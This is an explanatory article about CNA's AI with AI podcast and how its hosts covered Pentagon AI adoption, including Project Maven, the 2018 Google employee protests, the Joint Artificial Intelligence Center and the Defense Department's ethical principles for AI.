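# David Broyles and the AI with AI podcast on Pentagon AI adoption, Project Maven and the JAIC

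## What was AI with AI, and who made it?

AI with AI was a podcast about artificial intelligence and its military uses. CNA, a non-profit research organization known for its work for the US Navy, published it from late 2017 to February 2023. Its hosts were two CNA scientists, Andy Ilachinski and David Broyles, whom CNA called "Andy and Dave" in its short episode notes. The podcast's full title was *AI with AI: Artificial Intelligence with Andy Ilachinski*.

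The show ran through most of the US Department of Defense's first large effort to adopt machine learning. The department (the DoD, or the Pentagon) had started Project Maven, which used machine learning to analyze drone video, some months before the first episode. In 2018 it opened the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, or JAIC, to speed the adoption of AI. In 2020 it adopted five ethical principles for AI, and in 2022 it merged the JAIC into a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. Ilachinski and Broyles reported on this effort as it happened, in episodes that might also cover protein folding and robot dogs.

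### The show

In the first episode, Ilachinski discussed his recent report, *AI, Robots, and Swarms*, and the wider development of AI and autonomy. He also recommended some books and movies, according to CNA's *Welcome to AI with AI*.

*AI with AI* was running by 10 November 2017 and had probably started no more than two or three weeks before, though Ilachinski may have recorded the first episode somewhat earlier. The third episode and the one after it are both dated 10 November. In the second, listed by CNA as *AlphaGo Zero*, the hosts discussed the "late-breaking news" of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go from only the rules and overtook its predecessor in about three days. That news broke in October 2017, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a commentary on it, *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, on the 20th of that month. The note for the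 farewell episode in CNA's podcast feed puts the start "6 years ago", which would mean early 2017, but this is too early given the AlphaGo Zero discussion and the episode dates.

The seasons fit this date. "Version 2.0" of AI with AI (2018) began on 26 October 2018, and My Podcast Data's *AI with AI* lists Season 4.0 as starting in October 2020 and Season 5.0 in October 2021. By that count, February 2023 fell in a sixth season, which is perhaps where the "6 years" came from, though the true figure is a little over five.

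CNA released a new episode of *AI with AI* every Friday, a week after recording it, according to the podcast's home page. From October 2021, episodes were more often two weeks apart. Most lasted between 30 and 45 minutes. The episode of 4 June 2021 is typical. It covered eleven subjects in 35 minutes, so few of them can have had more than a summary and a comment. The hosts began with the first flight of a drone carrying Skyborg, the Air Force's software for autonomous aircraft. They then discussed British guidance on automated decisions in government, a Red Cross call for rules on autonomous weapons, two Senate bills on AI, a speech by the secretary of defense, a forecast of Chinese research output, two research papers, a think-tank report on drone policy and two books.

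In 2020 and early 2021 the hosts usually opened with "COVID-related AI news". Near the end of an episode they often featured a book, a video or a "fun site" of the week. Ilachinski once featured the April 1985 issue of the magazine *Byte*, which was on artificial intelligence.

The tone was light, and episode titles were puns, some so obscure that Broyles began the second season by trying to explain them. For the episode that CNA (2019) released on 29 March 2019, the hosts fed their past episode notes to GPT-2, a text generator from OpenAI, and opened with the imitation podcast it produced. The imitation ended by recommending a video called "The World Ends with Robots". Broyles later searched for the title and found no such video.

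Guests came from both inside and outside CNA. The biologists and computer scientists who build "xenobots", small living machines made of frog cells, appeared several times. Sam Bendett of CNA's Russia program also appeared several times and became nearly a regular after Russia invaded Ukraine. In November 2020, Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, discussed whether anyone can predict or understand what military AI will do. Some episodes had a single subject, such as the simulated dogfights of August 2020 in which a program from Heron Systems beat a human pilot.

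The last episode, "All Good Things", came out on 24 February 2023, and CNA described it as the "final (for now?)" one. The hosts covered a US political declaration on the responsible military use of AI and twelve test flights in which AI agents flew a variant of the F-16 fighter. They ended with Go, which was more or less where the podcast had begun. An amateur player, Kellin Pelrine, had found a weakness in a top Go program and beaten it by 14 games to one.

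### The hosts and Larry Lewis

Broyles is a chemist by training, with a doctorate from Cornell, and spent much of his career at CNA analyzing naval and ground operations. The older of his two CNA biographies, *David Broyles*, lists his background as mine warfare, improvised explosive devices, the Littoral Combat Ship and the Navy's system for reporting readiness. He analyzed electronic warfare in Baghdad and Marine Corps operations in Afghanistan, and he was the main CNA analyst for the admiral commanding US Fleet Forces Command in Norfolk, Virginia. *The Role of Special Operations Forces in Global Competition*, which he wrote with Brody Blankenship in 2017, argues that special operations forces should do more to counter the maneuvers of rival states. It is his best-documented publication from before the podcast.

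AI is more prominent in the newer biography, where CNA lists AI and autonomy among Broyles's specialties and credits him with a framework for deciding which uses of AI the military services should put first. The framework suggests that he took a practical interest in AI adoption. His paper *Superhumans* covers the implications of genetic engineering and of bioengineering applied to people. On 14 May 2021, a week when Ilachinski was away, the podcast carried a 15-minute interview about the paper from a sports radio program called *Titillating Sports*.

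CNA's *Our Mission*, a page about its Center for Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence, lists Ilachinski as a principal research scientist there. The report on swarms shows that he was writing about military autonomy before the podcast began.

Larry Lewis, who has a doctorate in quantum chemistry, founded and directed the center. He came to AI through studying civilian casualties. He had worked with the US military on how to reduce them, advised the State Department on the subject, and wrote the 2016 executive order on it, according to CNA's *Larry Lewis*. He also sat on the US delegation to the United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human operator. Lewis (2018) later addressed those talks for CNA, saying in *CNA Statement to UN Group of Government Experts* that he had taken part "first as a diplomat and now as a scientist".

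Lewis was a frequent guest in the podcast's first year. On 24 November 2017 he told the hosts of AI with AI (2017) about that month's session in Geneva, and he returned in February and October 2018. On 16 March 2018 he filled in for Broyles alongside Ilachinski, in the episode where CNA (2018) first reported discontent at Google over Project Maven. He appeared much less later on. The notes from July 2020 to the end list him as a guest only once, in October 2021, when he presented a CNA report on using AI to protect civilians.

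Lewis's opinions are easier to establish than the hosts', because he published them. In an April 2018 report, summarized in CNA's *Latest News*, he disagreed with a growing consensus at the UN that human control over targeting is the answer to the risks of autonomous weapons. He thought this "too narrow" and wanted governments to focus less on whether a person approves the final shot and more on outcomes, including everything that can be done to keep civilians from harm. Broyles and Ilachinski may not have agreed.

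### CNA and its client

CNA operates the Center for Naval Analyses, a federally funded research and development center. Such centers are private but do research for a government agency under a long-term agreement, in this case the Department of the Navy. CNA also sends analysts to work inside military commands, as Broyles did. CNA's *Our Leadership* describes one executive who oversaw CNA analysts at nine or more Marine Corps commands at once.

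The Center for Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence opened on 20 October 2017, within weeks of the podcast's first episode, and later held a panel at which the hosts recorded the show live. According to CNA's *Events*, the center's job was to bring government and private parties together so that the United States would be "at the forefront" of the field. It also worked for the Pentagon on the subject the podcast covered. In 2019 the head of the Navy ordered a framework for the service's use of AI, and CNA drafted it (Lewis and Vavrichek, 2019, *An AI Framework for the Department of the Navy*). A month later, *AI Safety* (Lewis, 2019) set out a plan, also for the Navy, for dealing with the technology's risks.

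So when Broyles or Ilachinski discussed the Pentagon's AI programs, they were discussing their employer's main client. Analysts who have worked at a fleet headquarters know things about how the services adopt new equipment that a reporter would struggle to learn. But they also have reason to be tactful, and their colleagues may have drafted the policy they are discussing. CNA's ties to the military and its contractors extend to its board. One trustee, the retired vice admiral David Johnson, was once a senior Navy acquisition official and now heads strategy for a division of the defense contractor L3Harris.

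CNA attached a disclaimer to the podcast saying that the views were those of the commentators and not necessarily those of CNA "or any of its sponsors". A remark by Broyles is therefore not a CNA finding or Pentagon policy. Sponsors could still put pressure on the hosts without asking for anything, but there is some evidence that the hosts at least did not avoid bad news. In July 2020 they covered an audit by the Pentagon's inspector general that had found gaps in how the department governed its AI. In May 2022 they reported that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had faulted the Navy for failing to account for the full cost of its uncrewed vessels. It is unclear from the note for that episode how critical they were of the Navy.

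### The AI Today interview and the surviving record

Kathleen Walch and Ron Schmelzer founded the AI research and advisory firm Cognilytica and ran their own podcast, *AI Today*. In August 2021 they came on AI with AI to talk about trends in business, the importance of education and "AI winters", the periods when interest in the field and funding for it collapse (CNA's episode note, *AI Today, Tomorrow, & Forever*). They then interviewed Ilachinski and Broyles, and AI with AI rebroadcast the hour-long interview on 24 September. CNA's note for the rebroadcast, *AI Today*, lists the topics as the biggest trends in AI, the obstacles to adopting it, "especially in military applications", and what had surprised the two men in four years of hosting.

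This is probably the best record of what either host thought about military adoption, because someone asked them directly and they had time to answer. But CNA's note includes only the questions, not the answers, and comes with no transcript.

The written record of AI with AI is a series of episode notes, mostly a paragraph each, unsigned and in the third person. The occasional "we" suggests that the hosts helped write them. The directory listing holds the last 100 episodes, from July 2020 on, and older notes survive on CNA's site and the podcast's own pages. Two of the 100 have no summary, only a link to a listener survey. Several episodes are repeats. A note dated 25 December 2020 describes the Pentagon's adoption of its ethical principles that February as "recent", evidently because CNA reran an old episode for the holiday without marking it as a repeat.

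The notes show what the hosts discussed and when. From the autumn of 2021 they also include time stamps, which roughly indicate how much attention each topic got. On 3 June 2022, for example, Ilachinski and Broyles spent just under four minutes on the Pentagon's plan to revise its directive on autonomous weapons, and a little over one minute on its new chief of responsible AI.

The hosts give their opinions only in asides, mostly about exaggeration. When China unveiled what it called an autonomous drone carrier, "Dave wonders" about the words "unmanned" and "autonomous". The hosts answered a Chinese team's claim to have run a model as sophisticated as a human brain with "not quite, though". In August 2021, when *MIT Technology Review* reported that hundreds of AI tools for catching COVID had helped nobody, they noted that they had been making the same observation. These asides are enough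 to call them wary of claims about what AI can do, but there is much less evidence of their views on military policy. One of their few judgments on policy dates from May 2021, when Bob Work published seven principles for using autonomous weapons in combat and the hosts called them "a useful way to discuss issues". Work had signed the order that created Project Maven when he was deputy secretary of defense.

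## How did the podcast cover Project Maven and the Google protests?

AI with AI covered the dispute at Google over Project Maven in four episodes between March and June 2018, usually within days of the news. The hosts later returned to Maven, or to the tech industry's attitude toward defense work, at least three times.

### What Maven's software did

Bob Work's April 2017 memo set up an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, better known as Project Maven. It had six members at first, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. In OTH Journal's *Interview with Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan* (2018), Shanahan, who directed Maven before moving to the JAIC, explained that one of the team's first concerns was drones recording more video than analysts could process.

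Maven used computer vision, software that picks out objects in images. Analysts and engineers, with help from a data-labeling company, first went through stored footage, cleaned it and labeled what it showed. The team then trained neural networks, programs that adjust themselves until their answers match the labels, on these images. A trained network could detect and classify objects in new video and alert an analyst. Trajectory Magazine's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* lists these as the functions the team wanted by the end of 2017. The team also had to fit the software into analysts' existing systems and keep improving it after deployment.

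Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, the team's chief, wanted to start with 38 classes of object, chosen mainly for the war against the Islamic State. He hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. He said that AI would not select targets in combat "any time soon", according to the Defense Department's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*. That December the team sent its first product, an algorithm for video from ScanEagle reconnaissance drones, to the Middle East (Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*).

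Google, one of several companies involved, signed its contract in September 2017 for work that would run into 2019. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, later described the job as "low-res object identification using AI" on drone footage.

### The protests of 2018

On 6 March 2018, Gizmodo reported Google's role in Project Maven, and a company spokesperson confirmed it to Vanian (2018) for *Defense Department Is Using Google's AI Tech to Help With Drone Surveillance*. Ilachinski and Larry Lewis's episode came out on 16 March, so given the usual week's delay, they probably discussed the news about three days after it broke. CNA's note for the episode, *Common Sense, Black Boxes, and Getting Robots to Teach Themselves*, mentions a report that "not all Google employees are happy" with the partnership, and this discontent soon grew.

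In April, Google employees sent their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, a letter saying "Google should not be in the business of war." It had over 3,100 signatures when it became public early that month and almost 4,000 later. The signers wanted Google to leave Maven and adopt a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology", according to Trajectory Magazine's *Google to Separate from Project Maven*. They feared that the military would use such software to track and target drone strikes more precisely. Castelino (2018) argued in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* that Google's work could help prepare the way for fully autonomous strikes.

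Google's management presented the contract as small and benign. Greene (2018), *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud*, calls the contract "limited" and says its overarching intent is to save lives. Suchman recounts in *Artificial Intelligence & Modern Warfare* that other defenders of Maven argued that better recognition would make drone operations more accurate.

The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Management described the software's task, finding objects in video, while the protesters worried about how the military would use the results. Anyone who defends the software by saying that more accurate recognition improves strikes in effect concedes the protesters' point, because that is true only if the software helps choose what to hit. Greene herself wrote that Google could not control "all downstream uses" of its technology.

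On 13 April the hosts opened with what CNA's *Pushback on AI, Meta-learning, and Robot Expressions* calls "two prominent examples of employees and researchers objecting to certain uses of AI technology". CNA did not name either group. The employees were almost certainly Google's. The researchers were probably the academics who boycotted the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology over reports that it was working with a major arms company. Castelino compares that boycott with the Google protest. More than 1,000 academics also signed a petition against Google's part in Maven, but that petition fits the 13 April date less well because it came after the employees' letter.

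Resignations followed in May. Castelino and Trajectory Magazine put them at about a dozen, whereas Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, wrote of "dozens". The lower figure is more likely because two accounts agree on it and Castelino wrote after Kelleher, when any further departures should have raised the count. The hosts discussed the departures on 25 May, straight after the White House's "plan" for AI. The quotation marks around "plan" appear in CNA's note, *Super-AI Reveals Answer to Everything*, and are the closest thing to an opinion in that part of it.

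On 1 June Greene told staff that Google would not seek another Maven contract when the current one ended. She refused to cancel the existing contract, as some had demanded, on the ground that Google Cloud "honors its contracts". Six days later Pichai published Google's AI principles, a list of seven aims, such as safety and accountability, and four kinds of technology that Google would not pursue. The four were:

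- technologies likely to cause overall harm;
- weapons, and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury;
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms;
- technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights.

Kelleher thought the wording too vague to show when it would apply. Maven, for example, finds trucks in drone video, so injury is hardly its principal purpose, but a lawyer could argue that it "directly facilitates" injury. Pichai also said that Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training and veterans' healthcare. The principles therefore fell well short of the ban on all warfare technology that the letter had asked for.

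Ilachinski and Broyles opened their 15 June episode, which CNA titled *Game of Drones*, with both decisions as "breaking news". They probably recorded it about a day after Pichai's announcement. Later in the episode they discussed a paper from Berkeley and MIT showing that image classifiers lost 4 to 15 percent of their accuracy on new pictures similar to those in the standard test. Any system like Maven's faces the same problem, because it must recognize objects in unlabeled footage.

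Google's departure did little visible harm to Project Maven. The Pentagon was already expanding Maven while Google's executives tried to calm their staff, according to WIRED's *Pentagon Will Expand AI Project Prompting Protests at Google*. A March 2018 spending bill had raised Maven's budget to $131 million, and the Pentagon requested $221 million for fiscal 2020, according to its budget sheet for the *Algorithmic Warfare Cross Functional Team (AWCFT)*.

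Google's employees were soon protesting again, this time against Dragonfly, a secret project to build a censored search engine for China. The hosts covered this in a September 2018 episode, along with extra money for the Pentagon's AI programs, an Electronic Frontier Foundation paper on the risks of military AI, and a Brookings survey on whether anyone should develop AI for warfare (CNA's *Enter the Dragonfly*). Dragonfly had nothing to do with the US military. Employees were by then claiming a say in whom Google worked for and on what terms, in defense and elsewhere.

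### Do AI professionals refuse defense work?

After Maven, many commentators wrote of a rift between the Pentagon and Silicon Valley. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tested the idea with a survey, and the hosts discussed the resulting report on 11 December 2020. CNA's episode note gives the report's subject but none of its findings.

Between March and May 2020, CSET emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills who worked at AI companies in six US metropolitan areas, and received 160 replies (4 percent). Of the 140 who answered the main question, 38 percent felt positive about working on a DoD-funded AI project, nearly 40 percent were neutral and less than a quarter felt negative (Aiken, Kagan and Page 2020, *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*). West Coast and East Coast respondents did not differ significantly.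 People who had worked on defense projects were more favorable than people who had not.

The survey also included an experiment in which each respondent read about one imaginary DoD contract that their employer was considering bidding on, and said how willing they would be to work on it. Two versions used machine learning to predict extreme weather for disaster relief, one for the United States alone and one with allies. Two others were for augmented-reality headsets for soldiers on the battlefield, and the fifth was for back-office administration. Of those who read about the US disaster-relief contract, 86 percent were willing to work on it, compared with 42 percent for the US battlefield contract, though that was only eight of 19 people.

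Aiken and colleagues also asked what people would do about the bid. Those who read about a battlefield project most often said they would avoid working on it. Very few in any group said they would resign or protest in public. The most common drawback people chose to working with the DoD was discomfort with how the department might use the work. Two-thirds did not know of the ethical principles that the DoD had adopted that February, and after receiving a link to them, over half said the principles did not change their willingness to work with the DoD.

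This is weak evidence against the idea that the industry refuses defense work. Because so few people replied, those who did may have differed from those who did not in ways nobody can measure. CSET also tried an invitation that left out national security, and the response rate hardly changed, which is somewhat reassuring. CSET's later *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* compared two surveys and found that most tech professionals in both were willing to work on DoD projects.

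The result is also compatible with what happened at Google. If a quarter of the staff at a company that large object to defense work, a protest letter can easily get 4,000 signatures. Maven, which analyzed drone video in a war, was also much closer to the battlefield project than to disaster relief.

### Maven without Google

On 6 May 2022 the hosts discussed the decision to give part of Maven to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite and aerial imagery for the military and intelligence services. The podcast ended nine months later, before Maven's largest expansion.

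The name Maven now usually refers to the Maven Smart System, a platform from the data company Palantir that combines intelligence with command and control. In 2024 Palantir won a five-year contract to extend it to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations around the world (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). A Pentagon official told a conference that more than 100,000 personnel were using it by September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The department's AI chief said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

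The United States has used Maven to support Ukraine against Russia, which the journalist Katrina Manson discusses in CSIS's *Inside Project Maven and AI-Powered Warfare with Katrina Manson*. Its heaviest reported use has been in the war with Iran that began in February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets with the system's help in the first 24 hours, and 13,000 within a month.

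Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the military mainly uses such systems to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. That differs greatly from Cukor's 2017 assurance and bears out the protesters' fear that Maven would become a targeting tool, although Google was no longer the supplier. Feldstein's own criticism is that leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Nine months into the war, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region.

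### Google's return to military work

In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. On 27 April 2026 it signed an amendment to an existing Pentagon contract that allows the military to use its Gemini models for classified work. It signed at 4 p.m. (Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*, 2026). More than 560 employees had published a letter that day asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*.

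The Pentagon may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". The contract includes a line that they are "not intended for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. According to experts cited in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), this line places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Google also has no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, reads the terms as obliging Google to remove technical safeguards that block anything lawful the government wants to do. In 2018 Greene had admitted that Google could not control every later use of its technology, and eight years later Google agreed to much the same thing in a contract.

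The letter eventually drew around 1,000 signatures, a quarter of the 2018 total, but Google did not concede. It said publicly that it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of companies supporting national security (Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, 2026).

Several things had changed since Maven. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over the project in 2018, told *Fortune* that layoffs had weakened tech workers and that Google had closed the internal social network and many of the mailing lists that staff had used to organize. A researcher at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, said many employees did not know about the 2026 deal. Refusal had also become riskier for the company. In 2018, Google only had to let one small contract run out. When its rival Anthropic rejected terms similar to those of the 2026 deal,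 the Pentagon labeled it a "supply chain risk" and told the military and its contractors to stop using its products. OpenAI and xAI had already accepted such terms.

Some staff resigned, as in 2018. A Google director left in June over the military contracts (Collins, 2026, *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*). In July the researcher Alex Turner published *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, an account of two months spent trying to prevent the deal. In October the research engineer Sofia Liguori resigned over Google's contracts with the US and Israeli militaries (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, credits her with helping to force Google to reverse its position on gagging former staff.

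## How did the podcast follow the JAIC and the Pentagon's ethical principles?

In April 2018, while Google's employees were signing their letter, the Pentagon's leaders were planning an office to apply AI across the whole department, as Project Maven was doing with drone video. Ilachinski and Broyles followed this office, the JAIC, from its first announcement until the Pentagon merged it into a larger one. Over the same years they covered the ethical principles that were supposed to govern its work.

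### A center announced before it existed

The idea for the JAIC predated Project Maven. In October 2016 the Defense Innovation Board, a new panel of outside advisers from companies, universities and nonprofits, recommended a "centralized, focused, well-resourced organization" to push applied research in AI, according to GovAI's *JAIC*. On 12 April 2018 Defense Secretary Jim Mattis told the House Armed Services Committee that he was looking at a joint office to "concentrate all of DoD's efforts", according to Asymmetric Dialogue's *Pentagon developing artificial intelligence center* (2018). A day later Michael Griffin, the under secretary for research and engineering, gave the office its name. Doubleday's *Pentagon to establish Joint Artificial Intelligence Center* (2018) reported that Griffin's staff were working out its structure and that it would include parts of the intelligence community.

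ExecutiveGov reported Griffin's argument that the armed services and the intelligence agencies were building AI tools separately and would move faster if they worked together. The usual reason for the hurry was China, and at the end of April The Washington Times (2018) presented the planned center as part of a race with Beijing for military superiority.

On 27 April, an episode of AI with AI (2018) covered Mattis's announcement, a UN meeting on weapons and a British parliamentary report. The podcast later reported the JAIC's "establishment" as breaking news in episode 1.33, CNA's *Detective Centaur and the Curse of Footstep Awareness*. CNA gives no date for that episode, but it almost certainly came out on Friday 8 June. AI with AI (2018) reported on 1 June that the Navy had dissolved its unmanned systems office, and episode 1.33 discussed a Navy official's defense of that decision. The episode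 on Google's withdrawal from Maven followed on 15 June.

That was 19 days before the Pentagon formally created the JAIC, so the hosts most likely meant the decision to create the center, which officials had been publicizing for eight weeks. They cannot have meant the founding memo, which appeared on 27 June. The memo also came too late for the AI with AI (2018) episode of 29 June, which the hosts would have recorded about a week earlier.

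### What the memo ordered

Patrick Shanahan, the deputy secretary of defense, signed the memo. He was not related to Jack Shanahan, the general who ran Maven and would soon run the JAIC. According to the law firm Covington (2018), the center was to speed up the delivery of AI, spread its effects across the department, and coordinate the department's existing work. Patrick Shanahan put the center under the department's chief information officer, Dana Deasy. Griffin, whose staff had been planning the center, remained responsible for promoting new AI technology but received no clear role in the center.

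Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* (2018) sets out the practical orders. Deasy had 30 days to consult the rest of the department and propose a list of "National Mission Initiatives", large projects on urgent problems, and the JAIC was to start work on them within 90 days. Maven would be the first. The services and agencies had to coordinate with Deasy on any AI initiative costing more than $15 million a year, but could run smaller ones on their own. The JAIC would also supply common standards, shared data and reusable tools. In his first paragraph, Shanahan called for "boldness and alacrity" and a commitment to military ethics and AI safety, probably with the Google protests in mind.

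CNA's Larry Lewis told Breaking Defense that the memo was "a big deal". He thought the department's most basic shortage was usable data. Its sensors collected huge amounts, but the services did not keep all of it, and much of what they kept was in formats not easily used for machine learning. Bob Work was also pleased, though he wished it had not taken so long and called the initial funding "quite modest". Futurism reported that the Pentagon had told Congress that month to expect a cost of $1.7 billion over six years. It put the number of existing DoD AI projects at about 600.

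### How the center worked with the services

Shanahan (2019), the JAIC's first director, told a Senate subcommittee in *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives* that the center would have two kinds of project. The JAIC led National Mission Initiatives, which dealt with problems shared by several services, using teams of its own staff and specialists on rotation from elsewhere in the department. Component Mission Initiatives dealt with problems specific to a single service, command or agency, which ran the project itself while the JAIC helped with funding, software, cloud computing and introductions to industry. Early discussions of these component projects ranged from suicide prevention to war planning.

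By March 2019 the JAIC had four national initiatives. One analyzed surveillance video and included Maven. Another was predictive maintenance, or forecasting which parts of a machine will fail so that mechanics can replace them first. The JAIC began this work with the H-60 helicopters of the Army and its special operations forces, because they had enough data to train algorithms and the center could measure the return on its investment. A third initiative adapted Maven's tools to help federal agencies respond to wildfires and hurricanes, and the fourth looked for intruders on the department's networks.

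Shanahan wanted "early, demonstrable wins" to persuade the rest of the department. Each project was also supposed to produce data, tools and testing methods that the next one could use, so that a second helicopter or disaster project would cost less than the first.

The JAIC's main weakness was its limited authority over the services. Shanahan told the senators that coordinating a project did not mean controlling how a service carried it out or paid for it, although Breaking Defense had described the JAIC as having oversight of almost all military AI. If the Navy preferred its own tools, the JAIC could do little except argue. Shanahan expected the center to get a larger role "when properly resourced".

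### From disaster relief to warfighting

The hosts reported on 21 December 2018 that the JAIC was "up and running" and discussed some newly released details, according to the episode note for AI with AI (2018). Deasy had said much the same on 27 November, the day before a large meeting with industry, as Shephard Media's *AOC 2018* (2018) reported. The center was still very new, and Shanahan became its director only around the new year.

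On 13 September 2019, AI with AI (2019) discussed two more JAIC projects. The JAIC was working on deepfakes, meaning faked video and audio, through a program at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Its biggest project for fiscal 2020 would include "AI for maneuver and fires", meaning moving forces and firing weapons. In July 2020 the podcast reported that the center's acting director had announced a shift to "joint warfighting operations".

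Shanahan told the senators in March 2019 that he was planning a substantial initiative for 2020 aimed at military rivals. The July 2020 note therefore probably doesn't show a change of course under new management, although he had announced his retirement in February 2020. The JAIC started with disaster relief and helicopter repair, but there is little reason to think that it ever meant to limit itself to them.

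The July 2020 episode also covered the inspector general's audit of how the department governed and protected its AI. CNA summarized the result as "a variety of gaps and weaknesses". The auditors acknowledged that the JAIC had begun to build a governance system, but they wanted it to add a standard definition of AI, guidance on classifying AI data, and a reliable way to count the department's AI projects. They also found that some military offices and contractors had not consistently protected systems holding AI data with ordinary security measures, such as strong passwords and checks for unusual network activity.

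The JAIC's job was coordination, but it could hardly prevent two services from building the same thing when nobody had a full list of their AI projects. In May 2022 the hosts covered a Government Accountability Office report that recommended the Defense Department improve its AI strategies and guidance, and the department's inventory of AI projects was still among the weaknesses.

On 18 December 2020 the hosts discussed the annual defense bill, in which Congress responded to the JAIC's lack of authority by strengthening its role. The bill gave the center "acquisition authority", the power to sign its own contracts, for up to $75 million a year, a small sum by Pentagon standards. Until then it had relied on other offices to buy things for it. The bill also moved the JAIC out of Deasy's office and had it report directly to the deputy secretary.

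The JAIC's new director, the Marine general Michael Groen, wanted it to build fewer products itself and do more to help the rest of the department build them. Much of what the hosts reported in 2021 fits that plan. In February they covered Tradewind, a JAIC program to speed up AI purchases, and in April they covered a request for companies to help prepare data for AI projects. In July they covered a program of data teams and traveling technical experts that Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks had announced in June.

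On 17 December 2021 the hosts opened with just under three minutes on the news that the Pentagon was creating a Chief Digital and AI Officer, whose office, the CDAO, would absorb the JAIC. The CDAO also took in the office of the chief data officer and the Defense Digital Service, a team of software engineers. The merger made some sense given Lewis's 2018 complaint, because one official would now be responsible for both the algorithms and the data they depended on. In May 2022 the hosts covered the appointment of the first permanent chief, Craig Martell, who had run machine learning at the ride-hailing company Lyft. That September they reported that the CDAO was about to open an online marketplace called Tradewinds, so at least one JAIC project had survived under nearly the same name.

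### Five principles

The Defense Innovation Board, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, had first proposed an AI center and also drafted the department's ethical principles. On 25 January 2019, the hosts of AI with AI (2019) discussed the board's announcement of its first "public listening session" on the principles. The JAIC contributed its views during the drafting. The board scheduled its vote for a public meeting on 31 October, according to the Defense Innovation Board's *Public Meeting Minutes* (2019), and the hosts covered the board's recommendations on 29 November.

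The podcast covered the Pentagon's adoption of the board's ethical principles twice. In CNA's *The Final Sunbrawler*, released on 27 February 2020 and rerun that December, the hosts discussed news that the department "will adopt" the principles. On 6 March, AI with AI (2020) reported that the chief information officer had formally announced the decision on 24 February. If the hosts recorded the first episode a week before its release, as they usually did, they were working from advance reports, much as they had with the JAIC in June 2018.

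The department's five principles are as follows:

- **Responsible:** DoD personnel exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI.
- **Equitable:** The department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
- **Traceable:** The relevant staff have an appropriate understanding of the technology and how it works, and developers use methods, data sources and documentation that others can audit.
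- **Reliable:** Every system has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life.
- **Governable:** Engineers design systems to do their intended job, to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to allow disengagement or shutdown if they misbehave.

The department softened the board's draft in a few places. It changed "avoid" unintended bias to "minimize", which is arguably just realistic, since nobody knows how to remove all bias from a system trained on real data. It also dropped the word "outcomes" from the draft, which had made people responsible for the outcomes of AI systems as well as their use. This second change matters more. If an officer used a system exactly as instructed and killed the wrong people, the officer would be responsible for the use under either version, but only the board's draft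 clearly makes the officer responsible for the deaths.

The principles are hard to apply mostly because of the word "appropriate". It allows them to cover both a payroll program and a missile, which need very different amounts of supervision, but a program manager cannot tell from the principles alone how much a particular system needs.

### Putting the principles into practice

Officials tried to answer that question in stages, and the hosts covered each one. In June 2021, the hosts reported that Hicks had issued six Responsible AI tenets and told the JAIC to start four activities to support them, according to CNA's *No Time to AI*. The tenets mostly concern the organization around an AI system rather than what the system should do. They cover governance, the trust of the troops who use the system, how the department buys and maintains AI, how it sets requirements, cooperation with outsiders,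 and training.

On 19 November 2021 the hosts discussed guidelines from the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military. The guidelines were written for companies and the officials managing their contracts, and were much more concrete, with a list of questions for each stage of a project from planning through development to deployment. Before any work began, for example, the project team had to define the task, say how it would measure success, identify who might be harmed, name the person with authority to make changes, and plan how to return to the old system if the new one failed. Because contractors can answer such questions and officials can check the answers, these guidelines are the most usable of these documents, but they applied only to the unit's own contracts.

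The department-wide plan, the Responsible AI strategy, came last. The hosts led with it in their episode of 2 July 2022, more than two years after the department had adopted the principles. The strategy was organized around Hicks's six tenets and assigned tasks to particular offices. By then the JAIC, which Hicks had put in charge of the effort, no longer existed as a separate organization. A few weeks earlier, the hosts had noted Diane Staheli's appointment as chief of responsible AI.

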